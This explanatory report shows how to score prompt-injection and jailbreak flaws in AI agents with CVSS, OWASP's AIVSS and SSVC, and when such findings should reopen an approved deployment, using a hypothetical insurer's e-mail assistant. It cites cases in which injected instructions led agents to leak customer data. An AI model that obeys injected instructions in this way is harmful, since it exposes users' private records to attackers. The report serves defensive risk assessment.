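CVSS rates a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, maintains it. In the current version, 4.0, an assessor makes eleven ratings to produce the *base score*. Five concern how hard the flaw is to exploit, for example whether the attacker needs an account or needs someone else to click on something. The other six concern damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data and actions stay correct) and availability, each rated once for the flawed system and once for other systems the attack affects. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

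The CVSS base score describes a flaw without reference to any one organisation. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, CVSS "is not a measure of risk", and FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against using the base score alone. If a supplier announces a flaw but withholds the details, NVD staff assume the worst and may score it 10.0. CVSS also has threat metrics, which record whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics, which adjust the score to a particular organisation. NVD supplies neither, so the deployer has to add them. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that most organisations never add them.

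The deployment matters more for prompt injection than for most flaws, because the damage depends almost entirely on what data and tools the model can access. In a chatbot with no tools or private data, an attacker who injects an instruction gets a strange answer on their own screen. In an agent that can search a mailbox and send messages, the same instruction can send other people's data to the attacker.

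Two worked examples from OWASP have very different base scores. An attack that gradually steers an assistant with no relevant tools into giving inaccurate answers scores 2.1. An attack that injects instructions into an agent that can run code and reach internal development systems scores 9.4. The tools explain only part of the difference, because the steering attack is also harder to carry out.

An earlier comparison, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), scored eight prompt injection attacks between 5.9 and 9.3 under the previous version of CVSS. The lowest- and highest-scoring attacks had the same ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, but differed in how difficult they were, whether they needed a user's help, and whether their effects spread to other systems. A deployer therefore can't look up a single severity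 score for prompt injection.

### How AIVSS adds the agent to the score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to what the agent can do, because a database flaw that is dangerous in a passive reporting tool is worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and e-mail it to a competitor. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March, and Resilient Cyber still listed it as current in July.

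The assessor first scores ten characteristics of the agent. Each gets 0 if absent, 0.5 if present but limited, and 1 if fully present. The last two columns of the table apply OWASP's criteria to the insurer's e-mail assistant, before and after the vendor switches on automatic sending.

| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Staff send | Automatic sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 0 | 1 |
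| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad tools with high authority | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Ordinary language directly drives actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely, with weak limits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Every step is traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
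| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on other roles as it runs | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its tools or write and run code | 0 | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | | **3.0** | **4.5** |

Automatic sending changes two factors. Autonomy rises from 0 to 1 because the assistant now sends messages to real customers without approval. Language rises from 0.5 to 1 because the wording of an e-mail can now lead directly to a message leaving the company, whereas before it only shaped a search and a draft.

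The assessor then calculates the uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), and the final score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base + AARS) × mitigation factor

The uplift closes part of the gap between the base score and 10. An agent with a factor sum of 10 would close the whole gap if attackers were already exploiting the flaw. The other two inputs each have three possible values:

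| Input | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | 0.50 | Unreported: nobody has published an exploit |
| | 0.97 | Proof of concept: a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists |
| | 1.00 | Attacked: attackers are exploiting the flaw |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 | Safeguards are absent or ineffective |
| | 0.83 | Safeguards are incomplete or nobody has tested them realistically |
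| | 0.67 | Safeguards are effective, tested and consistently enforced |

OWASP's defaults are 0.97 and 1.00. An assessor must show that a safeguard works before giving credit for it. The bands are the same as in CVSS.

### The insurer's scores

Nobody publishes a CVSS score for an attack technique in general, so the insurer has to make the eleven ratings itself. Suppose it gets a base score of 5.0 and does not lower it for mitigation. While the exploit is theoretical and staff send every reply, the uplift is (10 − 5.0) × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.75. The total is 5.75, which rounds to 5.8.

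| Situation | Factor sum | Threat multiplier | Uplift | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff send, exploit theoretical | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.8 | Medium |
| Staff send, working exploit published | 3.0 | 0.97 | 1.46 | 6.5 | Medium |
| Automatic sending, working exploit | 4.5 | 0.97 | 2.18 | 7.2 | High |
| Automatic sending, attacks under way | 4.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 7.3 | High |

The score crossed into the high band when the vendor changed a setting. The model's weakness had not changed since the day before, and no researcher had published anything new about it. An organisation that rescored only when it heard of a new attack would still have a score of 6.5 on file.

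Neither automatic sending nor the exploit was enough by itself to move the score into the high band. If the vendor had switched on automatic sending while the exploit was still theoretical, the score would have risen only from 5.8 to 6.1. The exploit alone raised it to 6.5. The formula multiplies the factor sum by the threat multiplier, so each event increases the effect of the other, as happened at the insurer.

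News that criminals are using the attack adds 0.1 to the score. The step from 0.97 to 1.00 can add at most 0.3 to the score of any agent flaw before rounding. OWASP gives two reasons for setting the values so close together. Attacks on agents often consist of ordinary language, so an attacker can reuse a published example without the technical work a conventional exploit might need. Attackers can also use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack, which shortens the time between publication and use.

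Those are good reasons to act before there are victims. But a report of real attacks also means that someone may already have taken the insurer's data, so the insurer should search its logs. A rise in the score from 7.2 to 7.3 doesn't show this, so the insurer should record exploitation separately from the score.

The threat multiplier also affects only the uplift, so a system with a factor sum of 0 gets the same AIVSS score whether the flaw is theoretical or attackers are exploiting it every day.

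### How fragile the result is

The insurer's 7.2 depends on judgements that another assessor could reasonably make differently. Automatic sending applies only to routine enquiries, so an assessor might call these non-critical and score autonomy at 0.5. The factor sum would then be 4.0 and the score 6.9, which is medium. The extra 0.03 for active attacks would then matter after all, because it would raise the score to 7.0.

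The assumed base score has just as much influence:

| CVSS base | Staff send, theoretical | Staff send, working exploit | Automatic sending, working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.7 |

The exploit alone would take the finding into the high band if its base score were 6.0, but at 4.0 the finding would stay medium throughout. The order of the rows and columns is more trustworthy than the exact point where the score passes 7.0.

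An assessor can also count the same fact twice. CVSS already rates whether an attack needs another person to be involved, and an employee who must press send is arguably such a person. The example holds the base score constant to isolate the effect of the ten factors. In practice, the insurer should decide whether staff review belongs in the base score, the autonomy factor or the mitigation factor, and count it only there.

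OWASP acknowledges that AIVSS scores are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank findings but do not measure the distance between them. A step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as one from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7, both critical, as equivalent. A difference that crosses a boundary between bands, such as 6.8 and 7.2, still counts. In the insurer's case, the exploit's publication and automatic sending each raised the score by 0.7. Only automatic sending moved the finding into a higher band, although nothing in the method shows that it was the more serious event.

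The same objection applies to the formula, which adds up ten three-level ratings as if half a point meant the same amount of danger in each. If the insurer keeps automatic sending but improves its logs until every step is traceable, opacity falls from 0.5 to 0, the factor sum falls to 4.0, and the finding drops back to 6.9, in the medium band. Better logs would help the insurer discover a theft, but they would not stop the attacker from receiving the customer's record.

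The uplift also pushes most findings towards the top of the scale. OWASP's ten worked examples have base scores in every band from low to critical, but after the uplift seven are critical and three are high. The assistant that gave inaccurate answers rises from 2.1 to 7.1, almost level with the insurer's assistant when it can send out customer records. OWASP says that such a large uplift shows that the deployment is the main source of risk, and advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on the flaw. That advice is useful for deciding what to fix, but rating every example high or critical gives less help in deciding what to fix first. The scores are this high partly because all ten examples assume a working exploit and no effective safeguards.

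### Credit for safeguards

The mitigation factor can lower a score much further than active attacks can raise it. With a working exploit and automatic sending, the insurer's score is 7.2 without credit for mitigations, 6.0 with partial credit and 4.8 with full credit. No measurements yet support the factor's lowest value, 0.67 (a 33% reduction), which OWASP calls a "provisional anchor". Its contributors agreed on the value and intend to adjust it as organisations report how well safeguards work.

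The arithmetic also conflicts with OWASP's description of the method. OWASP calls the CVSS base score a "risk floor" that the agent's abilities add to, but the mitigation factor multiplies both the base and the uplift, so the final score can fall below the base. In the insurer's original situation, 5.75 × 0.67 gives 3.9, which is in the low band and more than a point below the supposed floor of 5.0.

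Applying the factor only to the uplift would preserve the floor and give 5.5, but the insurer would then get little credit for a safeguard that blocks the attack completely. It may be better to drop the floor, since a strong barrier can make a serious flaw harmless in a particular deployment. The insurer could also account for the barrier in the CVSS environmental metrics, but then it must not apply the mitigation factor for the same barrier.

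Full credit for a safeguard limits every score to 6.7, because no total before mitigation can exceed 10. OWASP's example of an agent that runs an attacker's code falls from 9.9 to 6.6, which is only medium. Full credit therefore rules out a high or critical result, so a deployer who overestimates a safeguard could rate the worst findings as medium or lower. The second Rovo flaw and ReLeak both got past barriers that customers had reason to trust. A deployer should give full credit only after testing the safeguard against the attack in question, and should withdraw it when someone demonstrates a way around the safeguard.

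### Do assessors agree with each other?

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different people would reach the same AIVSS band. The paper catalogues 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. One rater scored the threats, and eight other people from universities and industry then rated a selection of 25. Each rated five threats that everyone shared and ten others, for 120 ratings in all. The eight raters filled in the CVSS ratings and the ten factors without calculating a score, and the researchers worked out the bands afterwards. The band matched the first rater's in 111 of the 120 cases. Any two raters of the same threat agreed on the band about 92% of the time (uncertainty range 85% to 98%).

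This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers described each deployment in advance, supplied written scoring rules and gave every rater two practice examples. An assessor at the insurer would first have to find out what the vendor's software can do. The 92% also includes agreement by chance, which can be high when there are only a few bands.

The study used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which has a different formula and slightly different factors. It averages the base score and the factor sum, then applies the two multipliers. One threat with a base score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5 scored 7.2 (high) in version 0.5, but the same numbers give 9.4 (critical) in the version 0.8 formula. Agreement on severity bands in version 0.5 may not carry over to version 0.8, and a score is hard to interpret without its version number.

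Assessors seem to find safeguards harder to rate. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two people rated 30 instances of AI security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. Their ratings matched for 60% of the instances and were within one level of each other for 96.7%. They disagreed mostly where documents described a control but the system contained no clear evidence that it was enforced. AIVSS uses a different scale but has the same problem, and a one-level difference there can move the insurer's finding from 7.2 to 6.0. In unclear cases, the researchers chose the lower rating for the control, which is a sensible rule for deployers too.

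Both studies are small. They support having two people score any finding near the edge of a band. The record should contain the base score, each factor, both multipliers and the AIVSS version, so that a later assessor can change one input without starting again.

### Decision trees

Some organisations have stopped using a number to set priorities. With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), they answer a short series of questions about a flaw, and the answers lead through a decision tree to an action. CISA's version has four outcomes, from "Track" (keep watching) to "Act" (fix the flaw as soon as possible).

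In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to defer less dangerous ones. Resilient Cyber describes the order as replacing deadlines based on CVSS with SSVC. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), urgency depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. The insurer could adapt these criteria to its assistant, but it would have to accept reliable reports of exploitation from any source, not only the catalogue.

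| Question | Staff send, working exploit | Automatic sending, working exploit | Automatic sending, attacks under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders reach the system? | Yes, by e-mail | Yes, by e-mail | Yes, by e-mail |
| Are attackers exploiting the weakness? | No | No | Yes |
| Can they automate the whole attack? | No, an employee must send the reply | Yes | Yes |
| How much control would they gain? | Partial | Partial | Partial |

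Automatic sending changes one answer in the tree and the start of real attacks changes another, so each can lead to a different action. In AIVSS, the attacks change the score by 0.1. The tree is also easier to explain to a manager, who can see which answer led to the action.

Somebody still has to decide what each combination of answers should lead to, which takes the same kind of judgement as choosing the weights in a formula. The answers can also be hard to obtain. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* acknowledges that organisations that issue CVE records rarely include an SSVC analysis, and recommends that AI companies use their models to attempt one for the flaws they find.

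Switching between CVSS and SSVC could reorder an organisation's whole list of findings. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared several scoring systems on ordinary software flaws and measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between CVSS and SSVC was about 0. Some of the disagreement may arise because the researchers divided CVSS scores into four groups to match SSVC's categories. The result does not show which method is better, because CVSS describes how bad a flaw is, while SSVC recommends what to do about it.

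OWASP is drafting an SSVC method for AI agents to complement AIVSS. It plans to use the AIVSS band to express severity and a decision tree to turn that severity into an action. For an organisation with only a few systems, the tree alone may be enough.

### Suppliers' own severity scales

Suppliers also label flaws on scales of their own, which need not match a CVSS band, as with Microsoft's "critical" label for SearchLeak.

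On 30 June 2026, Anthropic proposed a common scale for *jailbreaks*, techniques that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber lists its four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools already offer.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for.
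- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attack requires.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can obtain the technique.

These criteria suit a model provider deciding how urgently to respond to misuse of its model anywhere in the world, but they are a poor guide to the insurer's risk. An injected instruction to open another customer's record would probably score low for capability gain because it gives the attacker no new technical ability, but it is the finding that worries the insurer most. A jailbreak that produces expert help with hacking might score high on all four criteria but matter little for an assistant that drafts letters about burst pipes.

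Resilient Cyber similarly notes that the same jailbreak is a different event in a customer service chatbot than in an agent with access to live infrastructure. The newsletter also questions whether companies should control the scale by which others judge their models, and suggests OWASP's project as a more natural home for it. Its author is a founding member of that project, but the companies do have the conflict of interest he describes.

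None of these methods works well for a harmful answer that involves no security breach. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, distinguishes the two. A chatbot that returns another customer's order details has breached confidentiality, so CVSS applies. But a chatbot that produces hateful language may not have breached confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the harm depends on the audience. The same words would do far more damage in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Barlow's employer, Intigriti, runs programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws, and it agrees a separate severity table with each customer based on the outcomes that customer fears most.

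Intigriti sells this service, but a deployer can write such a table without buying it. In its own table, the insurer might rate a wrong statement about cover as low if an employee corrects it before sending, medium if it reaches one customer, and high if the assistant has sent it to hundreds of policyholders.

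## When should a finding reopen an approved use?

Before findings arrive, the insurer needs to write down what will trigger a review of an approved use, because a severity score does not oblige anyone to act. Some triggers can use the score, but others have to cover events that nobody scores, such as a supplier's new default setting.

### Kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
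|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | A finding scores 7.0 or more | Any serious finding, new or old | Findings just under the line; events without a score |
| Higher band | A finding moves from medium to high | A known finding that gets worse | New findings, which have no earlier band; changes within a band |
| Exploit maturity | Somebody publishes a working attack | Attacks that have become practical | Changes to the deployment |
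| Confirmed attack | Criminals use the attack on real victims | Thefts that may already have happened | Attacks that nobody has noticed |
| Broken assumption | Staff no longer send every reply | Changes by suppliers or the deployer | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |
| Several findings | Three findings are open on one deployment | Weaknesses that look minor separately | A single serious finding |
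| Date | Twelve months have passed since the last review | Gradual change; notices that nobody read | Anything urgent between dates |

Past cases show why one kind of trigger is not enough. A rule set at a severity score of 7.0 would have treated SearchLeak differently depending on whether a customer had seen its published score of 6.5 or 7.5. GitHub's new default for Copilot models had no score because it was a policy change. The fault that let Copilot use e-mails labelled confidential might have scored low because it apparently gave nobody new access, but it could still break an organisation's promise to a client.

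FedRAMP is the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use. Its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) treats an out-of-date statement about a control in a provider's security records as a vulnerability, which the provider must find and fix like any other. A deployer could apply the same rule to its approval records. But even an accurate record can mislead. With the second Rovo flaw, the statement "web search is disabled" remained true even though data could still leave, so only news of the working attack would have prompted a review.

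Small findings need their own rule because attackers combine them. SearchLeak relied on three weaknesses, two of them familiar web flaws that an assessor might have filed as minor. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) asks providers to consider how a new vulnerability interacts with earlier ones, including those they have already mitigated. The insurer could also check whether its open findings together meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. Adding up AIVSS scores would not show these interactions, because the scores only rank findings. Counting open findings is also crude, since three findings about wrong answers may be unrelated.

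A scheduled review date is the only trigger that doesn't depend on a finding. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, the purchasing agent's access became more dangerous as other agents came to rely on it, and no single event would have set off another trigger. A yearly review might have found the problem before the attacker did.

### Confirmed attacks

When real attacks begin, the insurer's AIVSS score rises only from 7.2 to 7.3. It was already above 7.0 and stays in the high band, so neither a rule based on crossing 7.0 nor a rule based on changing bands triggers a review.

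The order that CISA gave US agencies in June treats exploitation as far more important. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of the order's four yes-or-no questions, with a deadline for fixing the flaw in each case. The other three questions have eight possible sets of answers. For seven of these, known exploitation shortens the deadline. For the eighth, the deadline is already three days, and exploitation adds a check for signs that an attacker has got in. The insurer's answers from the decision tree would lead to these deadlines:

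| Situation | AIVSS score | Deadline in CISA's order |
|---|---|---|
| Staff send, working exploit | 6.5 | 60 days |
| Automatic sending, working exploit | 7.2 | 14 days |
| Automatic sending, attacks under way | 7.3 | 3 days |

The order binds only federal agencies, although CISA recommends the approach to any organisation. It counts a flaw as exploited only if the flaw is in CISA's catalogue. The insurer should also count a flaw as exploited if the supplier or a national cybersecurity agency reports that it has been, or if the insurer's own logs clearly show it. Under CISA's table, the insurer would not have to search for intruders, because the attacker gains only partial control. It should search its logs anyway, since the theft of even one customer record is serious.

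Attacks on a flaw can be confirmed years after it becomes public. In August 2026, agencies received deadlines of two weeks and three days for exploited flaws from 2015 and 2019 (ComplianceHub.Wiki, 2026). The trigger for confirmed attacks therefore has to cover findings the insurer filed long ago, whatever their score.

### Thresholds that organisations have published

OWASP advises organisations to reassess an agent on a regular schedule, after a material change such as a new tool, model or memory store, and after a significant change in known attacks. Before release and during major changes, a committee should rate each agent as high, moderate or low risk, using AIVSS scores and its own judgement. A higher rating leads to deeper testing and may require approval from a more senior board. OWASP does not set a score for any of these steps, so a threshold of 7.0 is the deployer's own choice.

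FedRAMP sets thresholds based on how badly exploitation would affect government customers. Its ratings run from N1, a minimal effect, to N5, a debilitating effect on more than one agency. In the two strictest classes of service, if a vulnerability is rated N4 or N5, likely to be exploitable and reachable from the internet, providers should treat it as an incident until they have reduced its rating to N3 or lower.

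Agencies that use these services are in much the same position as deployers. FedRAMP recommends that they normally examine only vulnerabilities that are rated above N2 and are either overdue for repair or accepted by the provider. They should review accepted vulnerabilities when the provider adds them to its report, and again if a change in how the agency uses the service leads to a new risk assessment.

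Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) relies mainly on scheduled reviews. Its *AI use case impact assessment* requires government agencies to review every AI use case covered by DTA's policy at least once every 12 months and report to a board or senior executive. If a use case outside the policy changes materially, the agency must check whether the policy now applies.

Relying only on scheduled reviews can be too slow, even when they are frequent. FedRAMP (2026) decided that monthly vulnerability scanning was not enough to meet CISA's order, and it made its new rules mandatory from 7 December 2026, about six months earlier than planned.

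### How to write a trigger

"Review the use case if the risk increases significantly" is a poor trigger because people can argue about what counts as significant. The insurer's trigger for automatic sending might read:

> If the assistant can send any reply without an employee's approval, the head of customer service turns off automatic sending the same day and arranges a review within 14 days.

Anyone with access to the settings can check this condition and get the same answer. Knox, a cloud provider that follows FedRAMP's rules, published its own method for setting deadlines so that security teams can reproduce the result without relying on one analyst's judgement. Each deadline is based on what exploitation could do, whether an attacker can reach the system from the internet, and whether exploitation is likely.

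The trigger names one owner, with a deputy for absences, because a message to a whole team can leave everyone expecting someone else to act. Under the Australian policy, in force since 15 December 2025 (DTA, 2025), each use case needs an accountable officer, and agencies must keep an internal register of these use cases (DTA, 2026). The owner needs the authority to restrict the system. But the head of customer service also depends on the assistant to get letters answered, so an assessor from another team should decide whether the condition holds.

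The time limits could follow the severity bands:

| Finding | Interim action within | Review within |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed attack, any band | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Critical | 4 hours | 3 days |
| High | 1 day | 14 days |
| Medium | 5 days | 60 days |
| Low | No action needed | Next scheduled review |

The review limits use CISA's intervals, and the limits for interim action are illustrative. A medium or low finding needs a review only if it meets another trigger, such as a broken assumption. If an event has no score, the assessor chooses a band and records the reason.

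An interim action reduces the danger before anyone decides the long-term future of the use case. For example, a provider can meet FedRAMP's time limits for vulnerabilities with a partial measure that lowers the rating, and finish the repair later. For an exploitable N5 vulnerability that attackers can reach from the internet, the limit is 12 hours in the strictest class of service and four days in the least strict. For an N2 vulnerability of the same kind, the limits are 24 days and 96 days. These are maximums, and FedRAMP expects providers to act much faster.

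The insurer should choose its interim actions in advance and make them easy to reverse. It could turn off automatic sending or restrict searches to the sender's own record. The person on duty can then act without calling a meeting.

When attackers may already be inside, the order of actions matters. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the agency's timetable for the most urgent exploited flaws. Staff identify the affected systems within two hours, begin containing the problem within 6 to 24 hours, and produce a report within 72 hours. They also preserve evidence early and coordinate that work with containment, because containment can destroy evidence. At the insurer, someone should export the assistant's logs before resetting anything. Automatic sending can be turned off before the export, since doing so should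 erase nothing.

### The triggers applied to the insurer

The insurer's three events meet different triggers:

| Event | Score | 7.0 or higher band | Working attack | Broken assumption | Three open findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher publishes an exploit | 5.8 to 6.5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| The vendor switches on automatic sending | 6.5 to 7.2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The provider retires the pinned version | None | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the first two are still open |

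The exploit meets only the maturity trigger. All three assumptions in the approval record still hold, and the finding stays in the medium band. The insurer had also assumed that nobody had shown a working attack, but it never wrote that down. If it had, the exploit would have met the assumption trigger too.

Automatic sending raises the score above 7.0, into the high band, but only if somebody rescores the old finding. The broken assumption is a reason to rescore it. If the vendor had made its change while the exploit was still theoretical, the score would have reached only 6.1, and only the assumption trigger would have applied.

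The retirement notice has no score because nobody has found a flaw. The assumption trigger should apply on the day the notice arrives, since the insurer needs to compare the old and new models while both are available. A deployer that used only a score rule would have held at most one review for the three events.

### How many reviews should an organisation hold?

The organisation with 40 use cases had 50 matched findings a month. If one in ten met a trigger, the organisation would have to do five reviews a month. Assuming each review takes 12 staff hours, the reviews would take 60 hours a month, compared with about 17 hours for assessing the matches.

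Suppose that four of the 50 findings really call for a fresh decision. No organisation would know this number in advance, but an example shows how the rule affects the load:

| Rule | Findings that meet a trigger | Reviews a month | Staff hours | Needed reviews held | Needless reviews | Needed reviews missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 1 in 25 | 2 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Middle | 1 in 10 | 5 | 60 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
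| Loose | 1 in 5 | 10 | 120 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Moving from the middle rule to the loose one adds five reviews and catches one more finding that matters. A review is worth holding if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the review prevents a loss, *L* is the size of that loss and *C* is the cost of the review. For the five extra reviews, *p* is one in five and *C* is 12 hours, so the loss has to exceed the equivalent of 60 hours' work. A leak of customer records would cost the insurer far more than that. A missed fault in a tool that summarises public manuals might not, so the organisation can use the loose rule for some use cases and the tight one for others.

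Staff capacity also limits the choice. If the organisation can hold six reviews a month, it can handle the middle rule's average load. But if triggers occur at random, seven or more reviews would fall due in about one month in four. The loose rule would add four reviews to the backlog every month. Apart from the interim action, a finding that waits for months in that backlog gets little more attention than one the rule missed.

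A finding about a model that all 40 use cases share could trigger 40 reviews at once. The organisation could combine these reviews, much as FedRAMP encourages providers to group related vulnerabilities.

Reviewing 40 use cases annually adds about 3.3 reviews a month. If every triggered review restarts the 12-month clock, and triggers fall at random across the use cases, annual reviews add only about 1.4 a month to the original five triggered reviews. Restarting the clock is justified only if triggered reviews examine the whole use case, because a review of one finding can miss the gradual changes that the annual review is meant to catch.

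### Raising and lowering severity

It makes sense for the insurer to require less evidence to raise severity than to lower it. If it raises severity by mistake, its staff send routine replies by hand for a few days. A stranger may be able to obtain customer records if the insurer lowers severity by mistake, because nobody will be looking for the problem.

One credible report that names the product and explains how the data moves should be enough to raise severity. FedRAMP similarly tells providers to assume that attackers can automate exploitation unless there is evidence to the contrary.

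Some early reports will be wrong, like the Cursor user's report of another person's files. Without a way to correct such mistakes, scores would only rise, and staff would stop taking high ratings seriously. Each score increase based on an early report should therefore have a deadline for someone to confirm the report or run a retest.

A supplier's announcement of a fix is not enough reason to lower a finding's severity. After Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in June, one of the ReLeak attacks got data out through Bing again. A customer who repeated the original attack in July would presumably have seen it fail and concluded that the route was closed. A retest therefore needs to try different ways of using the same route.

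The number of attempts also matters. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 200 failed attacks and no successes, the insurer can say only that the rate is probably below 1.5%. It would need about 3,000 failed attacks, with no successes, to say the same of 0.1%. Barriers in ordinary software usually need far fewer tests because they behave more consistently. If the insurer turns off automatic sending, a few test messages will confirm that replies now wait for an employee.

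Customers often cannot retest a hosted product thoroughly. In that case, the insurer should leave the severity rating unchanged and, if it continues the use, record why it accepts the risk. FedRAMP has a comparable rule for providers. If they will not fully mitigate or fix a vulnerability within 192 days, they must classify it as accepted and explain why. For other vulnerabilities, they must report earlier ratings and the time of each reduction.

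### Scoring just below the line

If a score of 7.0 leads to a review and restrictions on a popular tool, a team has a reason to score the finding 6.9. Scoring autonomy half a point lower, or giving partial credit for a safeguard, is enough to bring the insurer's own finding below 7.0. This can happen without dishonesty, because a busy team may choose the more convenient reading of an unclear rule.

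FedRAMP warns that providers who carelessly dismiss vulnerabilities as unlikely to be exploitable are more likely to be harmed by them. It also warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgements will count against a provider's certification, a penalty that doesn't apply to a team inside the insurer. Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014* reports a wider fear among critics that such rules could lead providers to race to meet automation and reporting requirements without materially improving security.

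One remedy is to have a second assessor from outside the team score the finding without seeing the first result. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the higher one stands. Scoring everything twice would be expensive, so the insurer could do this only for findings first scored between 6.0 and 8.0.

The insurer could also have someone rescore a random quarter of the near misses, findings scored from 6.0 to 6.9, each month. If an assessor scored one of these findings too low every month, the chance that at least one would be rescored within a year is about 97% (1 − 0.75<sup>12</sup>). The spread of scores can also reveal a problem. Suppose nine findings score from 6.5 to 6.9 and only one from 7.0 to 7.4. If both ranges were equally likely, nine or more of the ten would fall in the lower range only about 1% of the time. Honest scores may not be spread evenly, so this pattern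 would justify rescoring the nine findings but would not prove manipulation.

Triggers based on facts avoid most of the problem. Whether a reply can be sent without approval is a yes-or-no question, so an assessor can't shade the answer by half a point. A team could still avoid such a trigger by not checking the setting. FedRAMP requires providers to treat failures in their own detection process as vulnerabilities, and the insurer could likewise treat a missed settings check as a finding. The insurer still needs the score rule for unforeseen attacks, because it can write a factual trigger only for a change it has anticipated.

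## What do laws and official guidance require?

The insurer chose its own triggers for review, but laws, government policies and standards impose others on some deployers. Most of these triggers are a change in the system, an incident or a date. Few of the rules clearly require a deployer to reassess a use when a researcher publishes a new attack and the system stays the same.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

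The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to risk. It bans some practices, requires disclosure for systems such as chatbots, and sets its most detailed duties for *high-risk* systems. The European Commission cites an estimate from the drafting stage that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and life insurance. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about burst pipes probably falls outside both. If the insurer also bought a tool to price customers' life insurance, that tool would normally be high-risk.

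Whether a product counts as high-risk can depend on how it is used. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, treats everyday drafting and summarising with Copilot as outside the high-risk category. But if a company uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that ranks job candidates, the agent may be high-risk and the company may become its provider.

The Act defines a *provider* as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The provider of the insurer's e-mail assistant is the software vendor, not the company that hosts the model.

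### When the high-risk rules start

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed most duties for high-risk AI. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready for the original dates.

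National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that most disclosure rules kept their effective date of 2 August 2026. One requires that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. That rule may apply to the insurer's assistant once it answers customers without an employee involved.

The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems already on the market from the Act, unless their design changes significantly after the new dates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Suppose the insurer starts using its life insurance tool in November 2027, and a researcher publishes a serious attack on it a year later. Despite the attack, the tool would stay outside the high-risk rules unless its design changed significantly.

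### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

Article 26(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, gives deployers three duties:

- **Monitor:** they follow the system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions for use.
- **Suspend:** if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they stop using it. They also inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, without undue delay.
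- **Report:** if they identify a serious incident, they immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

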